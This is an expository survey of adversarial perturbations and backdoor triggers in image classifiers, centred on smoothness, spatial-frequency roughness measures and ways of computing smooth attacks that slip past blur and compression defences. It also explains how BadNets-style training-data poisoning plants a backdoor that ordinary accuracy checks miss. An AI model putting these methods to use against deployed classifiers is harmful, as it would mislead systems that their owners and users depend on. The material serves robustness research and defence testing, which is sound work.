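# Smoothness constraints on adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers in image models

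## Adversarial perturbations, backdoor triggers and spatial frequency

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, that assigns an image a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An attacker who can add a pattern to the image has two well-studied ways of getting a wrong label. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image that the attacker computes to make a finished model misclassify it. A backdoor trigger is a chosen pattern that makes the model return a chosen label because someone altered the model beforehand, usually by slipping doctored pictures into its training data.

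Adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers can both be smooth, meaning that they change neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. Most early attacks produced fine noise or small patches with sharp edges, and many defences rely on those features. A defence that stops noise may therefore fail against a smooth pattern, and testing it on smooth patterns would show whether it does.

### One example of each attack

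Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the large ImageNet collection. They computed the gradient of the model's cost with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that increases the model's error. Then they moved every value by the same small step ε in that direction:

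η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss that training minimises and η the perturbation. The step was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is too small for a person to see. After the perturbation, the network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

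Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a small step can have a large effect because the changes to individual pixel values add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A year earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such images and reported that they often mislead other networks too, even networks trained on different pictures.

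The standard example of a backdoor makes a detector mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who leaves the training of a traffic-sign detector to a dishonest supplier. The supplier pastes a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of some training pictures and labels the stop signs among them as speed-limit signs. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on pictures without the square was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows only that the trigger can still work when it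 is photographed on a real sign.

An attacker computing a perturbation has to find a pattern that already fools the model, and a smoothness requirement leaves fewer patterns to choose from. An attacker planting a backdoor chooses the pattern, and the model learns to associate it with a label during training. Gu and colleagues point out that this freedom could make a trigger less noticeable than a computed sticker. However, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. A universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model on most images, can be confused with a trigger because it looks the same in use, but the attacker computes it against an unaltered model.

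### Size limits, success and access

Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda with a gibbon. The usual limit is on an Lp norm, which for a perturbation δ with entries δᵢ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three versions are common. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, and L0, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that change. The gradient-sign attack suits L-infinity because it changes every value by the maximum allowed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this attack is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and keep the total change within the same limit. The most common of these, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image back into the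 permitted range after each step.

The effect of a perturbation limit depends on image size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour image but only 1.7 on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a common test set. The effect also depends on image content. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits from the MNIST set, yet a person could still read the digits because they are nearly black and white. Changing pixels in a photograph by the same amount, a quarter of the brightness range, would alter it grossly.

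That 89.4% is a success rate, the share of attacked images that receive a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly. A backdoor test requires both measures, as well as a control, because a sticker hides part of the sign. When Gu and colleagues showed stickered signs to a detector without a backdoor, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a backdoored detector, trained to give stickered signs a random wrong label, fell to 1.3%. The backdoor therefore accounts only for the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%.

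How much the attacker knows matters as much as the limit on the perturbation's size. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. NIST justifies this strong assumption as a way to test against the worst case. Its definition of white-box includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence and designs around it. In a query attack, the attacker submits images and sees only the model's outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final label. Recent query attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model, then tries it on the target.

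### Spatial frequency, the DCT and low-pass filtering

Lp norms ignore where the changes fall. Changing four neighbouring pixels by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives the same Lp norm as changing them by (1, −1, 1, −1), although the first pattern changes sign once and the second changes sign from each pixel to the next. The two patterns differ in spatial frequency, which is the rate at which brightness or colour varies across an image, measured in cycles per pixel or cycles per image. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) illustrates this with large structures such as tree trunks, which have low frequencies, and the detail of leaves, which has high frequencies. One cycle needs at least two pixels, a light one and a dark one, so the highest possible frequency in an image 224 pixels wide is 112 cycles per image. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*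 (2026) uses this limit as the top of the range for its analysis of perturbations.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns, each with its own frequency across and down the image. For an N × N image with pixel values g(x, y), the amount of the pattern with frequencies k and l is

D(k, l) = w(k) w(l) Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k / N] cos[π(y + ½)l / N]

where the w are fixed scaling constants. Nothing gets lost, since the coefficients D suffice to rebuild the image exactly. With the usual choice of constants the squared coefficients also add up to the same total as the squared pixel values, and this total is the energy of the pattern. Applied to the two rows of four pixels above, the transform assigns 85% of the first row's energy to the slowest varying cosine and 15% to the fastest. For the second row the shares swap places. JPEG compression uses the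 same transform. The Fourier transform, which many of the studies use instead, does a similar job with sines and cosines together.

A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies in an image and weakens or deletes the high ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, took the Fourier transform of the image, set every coefficient outside a central square of low frequencies to zero, and transformed back. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which weakens high frequencies gradually rather than cutting them off. A wider blur weakens them more. A perturbation that passes through a low-pass filter nearly unchanged is smooth with respect to that filter, and the energy the filter removes can serve as a measure of roughness.

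### Why noise stands out in a photograph

On average, the power in photographs falls off roughly as 1/f^α, where f is the spatial frequency and α is close to 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces this observation to two publications of 1987. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) also found a slope of about −2 over 12,000 patches from a standard set of nature photographs. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) shows that very different scenes have similar spectra, though mammograms tend to have a larger α. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) explain the pattern intuitively: colours in a picture mostly change gradually, and sudden jumps, such as the edges of objects, are scarce.

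Comparing slopes across sources requires knowing whether each refers to power or amplitude, because power is amplitude squared and its slope is twice as steep. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a typical amplitude slope of 1.2, which is a power slope of 2.4.

By a rough calculation, a 224-pixel image whose power follows 1/f² exactly has about 56% of its energy, excluding average brightness, at frequencies up to 14 cycles per image. Those frequencies make up only about 1.6% of the available frequency components. The top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, holds about 15% of the energy. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all components, so it has 1.6% in the low range and 75% in the top octave. At high frequencies there is little image energy to mask even weak noise, so a detector or a denoiser can look for it there.

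Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise depends on the model and the attack. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations spread evenly across frequencies, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. Against a network trained on perturbed images to resist them (adversarial training), the same attack produced perturbations that were biased towards low frequencies and had a spectrum similar to that of natural images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compared attacks over 100 images and found broad high-frequency content in perturbations from pixel-by-pixel gradient methods, but a strong concentration at the lowest frequencies in those produced by an image generator's decoder. Yin and colleagues warn against treating any such statistics as a property of adversarial perturbations in general, a habit they blame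 for many false claims of detection.

### Reasons to expect something from smoothness

The case for smooth patterns began as several conjectures, some of which could hold while others fail. The first is that a smooth pattern would pass largely intact through the many defences that compress, blur or denoise an image before classification. These defences assume that the attack lies in the high frequencies. Yin and colleagues predicted this weakness for JPEG compression and similar methods, because the ordinarily trained network in their experiments was vulnerable to perturbations at nearly every frequency.

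Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, argue that a smooth perturbation should survive being printed and photographed better than a noisy one, because printers reproduce fine detail poorly and cameras blur it. They also expect smooth perturbations to transfer better between models and to pass for shadows or other natural effects. If a perturbation does look natural, the attacker can make a larger change because it doesn't have to go unnoticed.

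Keeping only the lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies in each direction also reduces the number of values an attacker must choose for a 224 × 224 colour image from 150,528 to 2,352. An attack that learns one label per query should need fewer queries in a space 64 times smaller, provided that the space still contains good perturbations. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) includes a step that confines the perturbation to the low-frequency part of the image.

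The argument depends on that proviso, and the evidence from general frequency studies is mixed. In its favour, models do use low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered so heavily that they looked like globs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%. More directly, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD on models that handle both images and text, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 400 samples. The low-frequency attack scored 79.0% and 95.5% on the study's two measures of success, and the high-frequency attack scored 82.3% and 94.8%. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise concludes that adversarial examples are neither inherently high-frequency nor inherently low-frequency.

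However, Yin and colleagues found that the ordinarily trained network was hard to disturb at the very lowest frequencies. When random noise was confined to a narrow low band, it made less than half as many errors as two networks trained for robustness, one adversarially and one on noisy images. This suggests that extremely smooth perturbations may need to be larger to succeed, and that training against ordinary perturbations could leave networks vulnerable to smooth ones. It does not rule out very smooth attacks, because random noise is a much weaker test than an optimised perturbation.

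### Two meanings of "smooth"

The security literature also uses "smooth" to describe a model. A decision function is smooth around an image if small changes to that image rarely alter the label. Randomized smoothing, a defence based on this sense of the word, classifies many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and returns the most frequent label. This gives a provable guarantee against all perturbations up to some L2 norm. The L2 norm does not depend on how a perturbation is arranged across pixels, so the guarantee covers slowly varying and noisy perturbations up to the same limit.

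"Backdoor smoothing" belongs to the same family, despite its name. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, added Gaussian noise to each test image 250 times and computed the entropy of the resulting labels, W = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of noisy copies that the model puts in class k. If all copies get the same label, W is zero. Images with a working trigger had lower W than clean images, so noise seldom changed the predicted label once the trigger was present. The triggers were patches with abrupt borders, written over the lower right corner of the image. A spatially rough trigger can therefore produce a very smooth decision function, and a low W is no evidence that the trigger varies slowly over the image.

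## Measuring how rough a perturbation is

The entropy W describes how steady a model's answers are. To measure how slowly a pattern varies across the image, a tester has to compute a number from the pattern itself. Researchers have used several such measures, which can rank the same two patterns in opposite orders, so a claim that a perturbation is smooth means little without the measure used.

### The energy of what a filter removes

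Dabouei and colleagues blur the perturbation and measure what the blur took away:

Ω(r; h) = ‖r − r∗h‖²

Here r is the perturbation and h is the kernel of a low-pass filter, the weights the filter uses to average each pixel with its neighbours. The symbol ∗ is convolution, which applies those weights at every pixel, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares.

The same quantity has a form in spatial frequencies. A symmetric filter multiplies a wave of frequency ω by a fixed factor H(ω), the filter's response. Subtracting the blurred wave from the original leaves a fraction 1 − H(ω) of its amplitude, and so (1 − H(ω))² of its energy. Like the DCT, a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves total energy, so adding up over all frequencies gives

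Ω(r; h) = Σ |R(ω)|² (1 − H(ω))²

where R is the Fourier transform of r. Note that Ω is the energy of the removed part, which is not the same as the drop in energy. A filter that halves a wave's amplitude leaves a quarter of its energy, a drop of 75%. The removed part also has half the amplitude, so it contributes only 25% of the wave's energy to Ω.

Doubling every value of r doubles r − r∗h and multiplies Ω by four, so a large, smooth perturbation can have a higher Ω than a small, noisy one. Dabouei and colleagues therefore divide Ω by the perturbation's total energy to get the normalised roughness, Ω/‖r‖². Doubling r also multiplies ‖r‖² by four, so the ratio stays the same.

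A small kernel shows how the numbers behave. Take a single row of pixels and the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). In a wave of frequency ω radians per pixel, the average of a pixel's two neighbours is cos ω times the pixel's own value, so the response is

H(ω) = 1/2 + (cos ω)/2 = (1 + cos ω)/2

and the normalised roughness of the wave is (1 − H)² = ((1 − cos ω)/2)². For the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, …), ω is π and the result is 1, because the filter averages the pattern away completely. For (1, 1, −1, −1, …), which has period 4, the filter halves every value and the result is 0.25. A wave of period 8 has about 0.021 and a constant has 0. For slow waves, doubling the period cuts normalised roughness about sixteenfold.

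These values belong to that kernel only. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), for example, builds its smoothing term on a mean filter, which gives every pixel in a window the same weight. Dabouei and colleagues use a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel and a width of 5. Applied to the same rows of pixels, the three kinds of filter give these normalised values:

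| Pattern | Weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | Mean of 3 pixels | Gaussian, 5 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 1.78 | 0.95 |
| Period 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Period 8 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value exceeds 1 because averaging over three pixels inverts the alternating pattern and reduces it to a third of its strength, so the difference between the original and the blurred version is larger than the original.

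White noise, a useful reference point, has a normalised roughness of about 0.76 under the two-dimensional Gaussian filter. Dabouei and colleagues measured the roughness of perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and ignores smoothness, on five ImageNet networks. The average was between 0.795 and 0.871 on four of them, which is rougher than white noise, and 0.658 on the fifth, Inception-v3. Their own smooth attack, SmoothFool, averaged between 0.035 and 0.051 on the same networks.

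Their results also show that the choice between Ω and its normalised version can change which attack ranks as rougher. One of their baselines adds Ω to the attack's objective as a penalty, and another randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. Against VGG16, the penalty attack had the lower average Ω (0.089, against 0.104 for the colour shift) but the higher normalised roughness (0.358 against 0.238). The same reversal occurred with ResNet-101. Ω is suited to measuring how much fine detail an attack adds to the image, and normalised roughness to describing the shape of the pattern.

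### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and needs no filter. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) uses the version with absolute values:

TV(r) = Σ |r(i+1, j) − r(i, j)| + |r(i, j+1) − r(i, j)|

where i and j number the rows and columns. In that paper r is the perturbation after a mask has set everything outside the sticker to zero, so the jump at the sticker's outline counts as well. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) and *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) give another version, which squares the two differences at each pixel, adds them and takes the square root. At a pixel that differs by 1 from both neighbours, the absolute version contributes 2 and the square-root version 1.41. According to the survey, Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced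 the formula, Sharif and colleagues brought it into adversarial attacks, and many later attacks adopted it.

Doubling a perturbation doubles its total variation. Along a row, a rise of 2 contributes 2 whether it happens between two adjacent pixels or gradually over the whole width, so total variation does not distinguish a sharp edge from a gentle ramp. Total variation increases when the pattern keeps going up and down. Summing the squared differences, without taking the root, does distinguish the edge from the ramp. Over 64 pixels, the sharp rise gives 4 and an even ramp gives 0.06. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) treats both measures as members of one family, with total variation at exponent 1 and the sum of squared differences at exponent 2.

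### Energy in DCT bands

A band measure transforms the perturbation with the DCT, divides the coefficients into low and high frequencies, and computes the share of energy in one group. The main design choice is where to set the boundary between the two groups.

*SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026) measures how much of a perturbation's energy is high-frequency. It divides a 512 × 512 perturbation into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and transforms each block into 64 frequency coefficients. The standard JPEG table for brightness lists how coarsely JPEG compression rounds each coefficient, and those with a table value of 40 or more count as high-frequency, a split taken from *FaceShield* (2024). Over 10 face images, an ordinary PGD perturbation had 42% of its energy in the high band, which Cho and colleagues describe as substantial. However, white noise would have 64% of its energy there, because the band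 contains 41 of the 64 coefficients, so the PGD perturbation was smoother than white noise by this measure.

The JPEG table also treats horizontal and vertical frequencies differently. A wave of five sixteenths of a cycle per pixel counts as high-frequency if it runs across the image but low-frequency if it runs down it, so rotating a pattern by 90 degrees can change its measured roughness.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) transforms the whole image at once and avoids uneven band sizes by choosing low and high bands with equal numbers of coefficients. If the low band of a 224 × 224 image is the 112 lowest frequencies in each direction (12,544 coefficients), the matching high band is roughly the 30 highest-frequency rows and columns. White noise then has the same energy in both bands.

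A figure of this kind can rise or fall with smoothness. Cho and colleagues also report a "frequency rate", which is low-band energy divided by high-band energy and so increases as the perturbation gets smoother. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) compares average absolute values in the two bands instead of energy. Its constraint on low frequencies raised the high-frequency share from 39.74% to 50.63%, but the high-frequency amount fell from 11.47 to 6.98 because the whole perturbation shrank. Both figures are needed to describe this change properly.

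*Latent Transfer Attack* plots average power against frequency, from zero to the highest frequency the pixels can represent, and also gives energy totals for coarse bands, so its measurements don't depend on a single boundary. The full curve shows much more than one ratio, although averaging over directions hides any difference between horizontal and vertical patterns. Cho and colleagues also examine a perturbation's rank, the number of row-times-column patterns needed to build it, and find that later components tend to contain higher frequencies. They caution that rank and frequency are distinct. For example, alternating vertical stripes have rank one, the lowest possible, but are as rough as stripes can be.

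A detector usually has only the altered image, so it has to measure roughness from that. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) computes a statistic from the energy of the image's brightness gradients. On one 227 × 227 photograph of peppers, adding a low-frequency wave with the same maximum change as the attacks, 16/255, left the statistic at 0.99 times its clean value, while the gradient-sign and PGD perturbations clearly raised it. This suggests that the statistic responds to frequency rather than amplitude, though one photograph is weak evidence.

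### Roughness relative to the source image

Everything so far ignores the picture underneath. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, treat the pixels as a network, or graph, in which each pair of pixels i and j has a weight. The weight is the product of a term for how similar the two pixels are in the source image and a term for how close together they lie, and it is usually zero except for near neighbours. Their smoothness term is

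Σ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖²

where r̂ᵢ is the perturbation at pixel i divided by the square root of that pixel's total weight. Neighbours of similar colour have a large weight, so a difference between their perturbations costs a lot. Neighbours on opposite sides of an object's outline have a small weight, and the perturbation may jump there almost for free. This is the basis for smoothing guided by the image.

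Because of the division by total weight, the graph measure can be positive for a constant perturbation, since pixels near an outline have a lower total weight than pixels in a flat area. The filter-based and total variation measures are zero for a constant perturbation. Like Ω, the graph measure quadruples when the perturbation doubles.

### Where the measures part ways

The table below compares two perturbations of a row of 64 pixels. One is a step edge, with −1 on the left half and +1 on the right. The other is a faint ripple that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05. For Ω, the weights are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and the row is mirrored at its ends. The high DCT band is the upper half of the frequencies. For the graph measure, each pair of neighbouring pixels has weight 1, or 0.01 if an outline in the source image separates them, and the result is not divided by the total weight.

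| Measure | Step edge | Faint ripple | Rougher pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω | 0.5 | 0.16 | Step |
| Normalised roughness | 0.008 | 1 | Ripple |
| Total variation | 2 | 6.3 | Ripple |
| High-band DCT energy | 0.64 | 0.16 | Step |
| High-band DCT share | 1% | 99% | Ripple |
| Graph measure, flat source image | 4 | 0.63 | Step |
| Graph measure, source outline at the step | 0.04 | 0.62 | Ripple |

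The ripple consists entirely of fine detail but has little energy, so its share of fine detail is high and the amount is low. The step is mostly two flat areas, and its one sharp edge adds little to the total. Total variation ranks the ripple first, but it would rank the step first if the ripple's amplitude were below about 0.016.

A patch or sticker can have low normalised roughness even if its border is abrupt and easy to see. In one dimension, a solid block 12 pixels wide on an unchanged background has a roughness of 0.0208 with the same kernel, slightly less than a pure wave of period 8. Also reporting the largest difference between neighbouring pixels would reveal such a border.

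### Smoothness and the choice of Lp norm

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, a February 2026 preprint by Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, is the most extensive attempt so far to compare the smoothness of different attacks. They tested how the p in an Lp size limit affects the pattern an attack produces, using values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For an attack step on a linear model, ignoring the limits on pixel values, the best perturbation under an Lp limit changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This power is 1 at p = 2, 2 at p = 1.5 and 10 at p = 1.1, so at low p nearly all the change goes to the few pixels with the largest gradients.

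They measured smoothness in three ways, with higher values meaning smoother. Two come from one formula,

T(r) = −∫ exp(−α) |C_α(r) − r| dα

where C_α is a smoothing operation of strength α. One version uses Gaussian blur with standard deviation α and the other a low-pass filter whose cutoff falls as α rises. Both use ten strengths from 1 to 10. The exponential weights put about 63% of the total on α = 1 and 23% on α = 2, so the Gaussian version depends mainly on a blur of one or two pixels.

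The remaining measure predicts each pixel from its neighbours. It draws a straight line from each neighbour to the pixel, using the neighbour's value and slope (a first-order Taylor approximation), and averages the predictions. The measure is minus the L2 distance between the predicted and actual patterns. Eilers and colleagues allow any numerical approximation of the slope, and the choice can matter a great deal. If the slope at a pixel is half the difference between its two neighbours, a common choice, the prediction for the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1, …) is exact. The measure would then rate that pattern as perfectly smooth, although the three-pixel kernel gives it 0.25.

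Eilers and colleagues measured sparsity, the extent to which a few pixels account for most of the change, using the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, both standard. The experiments covered five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs) and four transformers (two ViTs and two Swins), fine-tuned on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102 and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. Each model had an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one. For every model, dataset and p, they chose the size limit that reduced accuracy to one third of its clean value, so a model with 90% clean accuracy would fall to 30%. This made the attacks about equally effective, though their sizes differed.

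Measured smoothness rose until p reached about 1.4, then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, although the L1 norm would suggest a peak at p = 1, and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Some of the irregularity near p = 1 arises because the software uses a different attack algorithm for p = 1 than for all higher values. To choose the best p, the researchers rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and picked the p that maximized the lowest one. The best p was about 1.3 for convolutional networks. It varied more for transformers, often falling between 1.4 and 1.5, and averaged 1.7 for adversarially trained Swin-T. Overall, the researchers recommend a p between 1.3 and 1.5.

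The method will always choose an intermediate value if one rescaled curve rises from 0 to 1 while another falls from 1 to 0, so finding that one came out best is not very informative. The location of the optimum is more informative, but it depends on weighting all five measures equally and on stopping at p = 2.

More seriously, the smoothness measures depend on perturbation size. None of the formulas divides by the norm of r, so doubling a perturbation doubles its measured roughness, although the two sparsity measures do not change. Rescaling the curves afterwards does not correct this, because it divides all values on a curve by the same range rather than dividing each by the size of its own perturbation.

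The size of the perturbation probably varies with p. On a linear model, the attack at p = 2 produces a perturbation proportional to the gradient, which achieves a given effect with the smallest L2 norm. At lower p, the same effect takes a larger L2 norm. Concentrating the change on fewer pixels need not make its shape rougher. With the three-pixel kernel, for example, a single altered pixel and white noise both have a normalised roughness of 0.375. Some of the reported increase in smoothness with p, perhaps most of it, could therefore come from perturbations getting smaller. Eilers and colleagues have published their code, so it would be easy to check this by dividing each value by the perturbation's norm.

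They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied smoothness measures for adversarial attacks. This is mistaken, because Dabouei and colleagues defined Ω in 2019, normalised it and reported averages for nine networks. The 2026 paper does not cite them, although its formula reduces to minus the square root of Ω, apart from a constant, when it uses a single blur width and an L2 distance. It does cite Zhang and colleagues, who also had a smoothness term, though they used it as a penalty in an attack. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) measured the distance between the low-frequency parts of two images. The Taylor measure and the averaging over many filter strengths do seem to be new.

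### What a comparable figure requires

The first details to report are the filter and its width, since the measured roughness of a period-4 pattern ranges from 0.25 to 0.50 across the three filters compared above. For a band measure, the report needs to include the transform, the block size and the exact set of coefficients that count as high-frequency.

Width in pixels means little without the resolution. A wave with 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image has a period of 8 pixels and, with the three-pixel kernel, a normalised roughness of 0.021. Across a 448-pixel image, the same 28 cycles have a period of 16 pixels and a normalised roughness of 0.0014. Dabouei and colleagues used a blur of 1 pixel on 28-pixel digits, 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images and much larger ImageNet photographs, so their figures for different datasets measure detail at different scales relative to the picture. Roughness also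 depends on whether it is measured before or after rounding to whole grey levels, because rounding turns a slow wave into a series of steps. For a wave with an amplitude of 2 grey levels and a period of 112 pixels, rounding raises normalised roughness from less than a millionth to about 0.004.

Border handling has an effect of similar size. A filter needs values beyond the edge of the image, which software may supply by filling with zeros or mirroring the pattern. Filling with zeros gives a constant row of 32 pixels a normalised roughness of 0.004 instead of 0. The error grows with the width of the filter and matters most for the smoothest perturbations.

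Measurements of a colour perturbation depend on how the channels are combined and which colour space is used. Cho and colleagues add up energy over the red, green and blue channels before taking the ratio. If one channel has 90 units of energy, 10% of it high-frequency, and another has 10 units, 90% of it high-frequency, the pooled share is 18%, but the average of the two shares is 50%. Dabouei and colleagues measured the size of the colour-shift perturbations in hue, saturation and brightness, and note that it would be about ten times larger in red, green and blue.

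A paper that reports roughness has to state whether Ω was divided by total energy and whether averaging came before or after the division. Without this normalisation, Ω depends on the pixel scale, and moving from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies it by 65,025. The order matters because the average of the ratios can be far from the ratio of the averages. For the penalty attack on ResNet-101, Dabouei and colleagues report an average Ω of 0.083 and an average L2 norm of 4.82, which implies an average energy of at least 23. Dividing the average Ω by the average energy gives at most 0.004, yet the average normalised roughness is 0.300. A few very large, smooth perturbations could cause this gap, as could averaging over different sets of images. Publishing the values for individual images would let readers find out which.

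## Computing a smooth perturbation

A smooth attack has to change the label using a pattern that varies slowly. To do this, attackers add a roughness penalty to the loss, filter the gradient or the perturbation at every step, or search only among low-frequency DCT coefficients. All three methods use the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks.

### A roughness penalty in the loss

The penalty method minimises a sum such as

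−J(x + r, y) + λ Ω(r)

where J is the classification loss for the correct label y and λ sets the price of roughness. Any roughness measure with a usable gradient, such as total variation, can take the place of Ω. The method needs only one extra term in existing attack code, and it lets the perturbation keep some fine detail where that detail helps the attack most.

The main drawback is that λ sets how heavily roughness is penalized but does not cap it. An attacker who wants a particular roughness has to find the right λ by trial and error, and a value that works for one image may make the attack fail on another.

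A linear model shows what the penalty does to the pattern. Suppose the label changes once wᵀr reaches some value c, where w is the model's gradient, and the attacker minimises ‖r‖² + λΩ(r) subject to wᵀr = c. A component of frequency ω then costs 1 + λ(1 − H(ω))² per unit of energy, where H is the response of the filter that defines Ω. A component that costs k times as much gets 1/k of the amplitude, so the best perturbation is w passed through a filter with response

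1 / (1 + λ(1 − H(ω))²)

This is a low-pass filter, but it never reaches zero. With λ = 9, the finest detail keeps a tenth of its amplitude.

The graph-based penalty used by Zhang and colleagues ties each pixel only to its near neighbours, so smoothness spreads slowly across the image even when the penalty is large, and every iteration requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. They therefore recommend smoothing the whole perturbation at each iteration instead.

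### Filtering at each step

The simplest filtering attack blurs the gradient before taking the step. An attack that blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter won the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, according to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applies a radial low-pass filter to the gradients when attacking models that handle images and text. This filter treats waves of the same frequency alike, whatever their direction.

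Blurring the gradient may seem arbitrary, and *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) objects that most frequency-based attacks don't solve a stated problem. These attacks filter the gradient but still enforce an Lp limit, which doesn't account for frequency. The paper replaces the Lp limit with rᵀMr ≤ ε², where the matrix M penalizes some patterns more than others. Under this limit, the steepest step is proportional to M⁻¹v, where v is the gradient.

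Their own M is built from a set of short, localised waves and isn't designed for smoothness, but the result also applies to smooth attacks. If M is chosen so that rᵀMr = ‖r‖² + λΩ(r), then M⁻¹ is exactly the low-pass filter derived above. Filtering the gradient is therefore the correct step for an attacker with a joint limit on size and roughness, if the filter matches that limit.

How strongly a filter smooths the perturbation depends on where the attack applies it. Zhang and colleagues optimise a hidden pattern z and submit the smoothed version r = Sz, where S is the smoothing operation. If v is the gradient with respect to r, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀv, so a plain gradient step moves r in proportion to SSᵀv. This applies the filter twice, whereas an attack that only blurs the gradient applies it once and moves r in the direction Sv. Two attacks that report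 the same blur width can therefore produce different patterns.

The filter can also be too weak to have much effect. In *TESSER*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) blur the attacked image in every PGD iteration with a kernel that is 3 pixels wide and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Along a single row, that kernel preserves 57% of the amplitude of an alternating pattern. They report a 12% reduction in high-frequency energy, which is small compared with the reduction SmoothFool achieves below.

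Attacks with an L-infinity limit can also lose smoothness because they usually keep only the sign of each gradient value. Taking the sign of a slow sine wave gives a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges that its L-infinity perturbations contain frequencies outside the chosen ones, while its L2 perturbations do not. *BlurGuard* (2025), a method that perturbs pictures to protect them from AI editing, notes that sign-based steps can add noise to the gradient.

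Filtering once more at the end removes the leaked detail, but some filters can push the perturbation past the limit ε. For example, keeping only the lowest-frequency component of a square wave of height ε gives a wave with a peak of 1.27ε. A Gaussian filter avoids this because its weights are positive and sum to 1, so its output can't exceed ε anywhere.

*BlurGuard* also tried optimising the blur strengths for the attack's objective, but this conflicted with the method's penalty on the power spectrum and led to a looser frequency band. An attacker who wants a given smoothness probably has to fix the filter beforehand.

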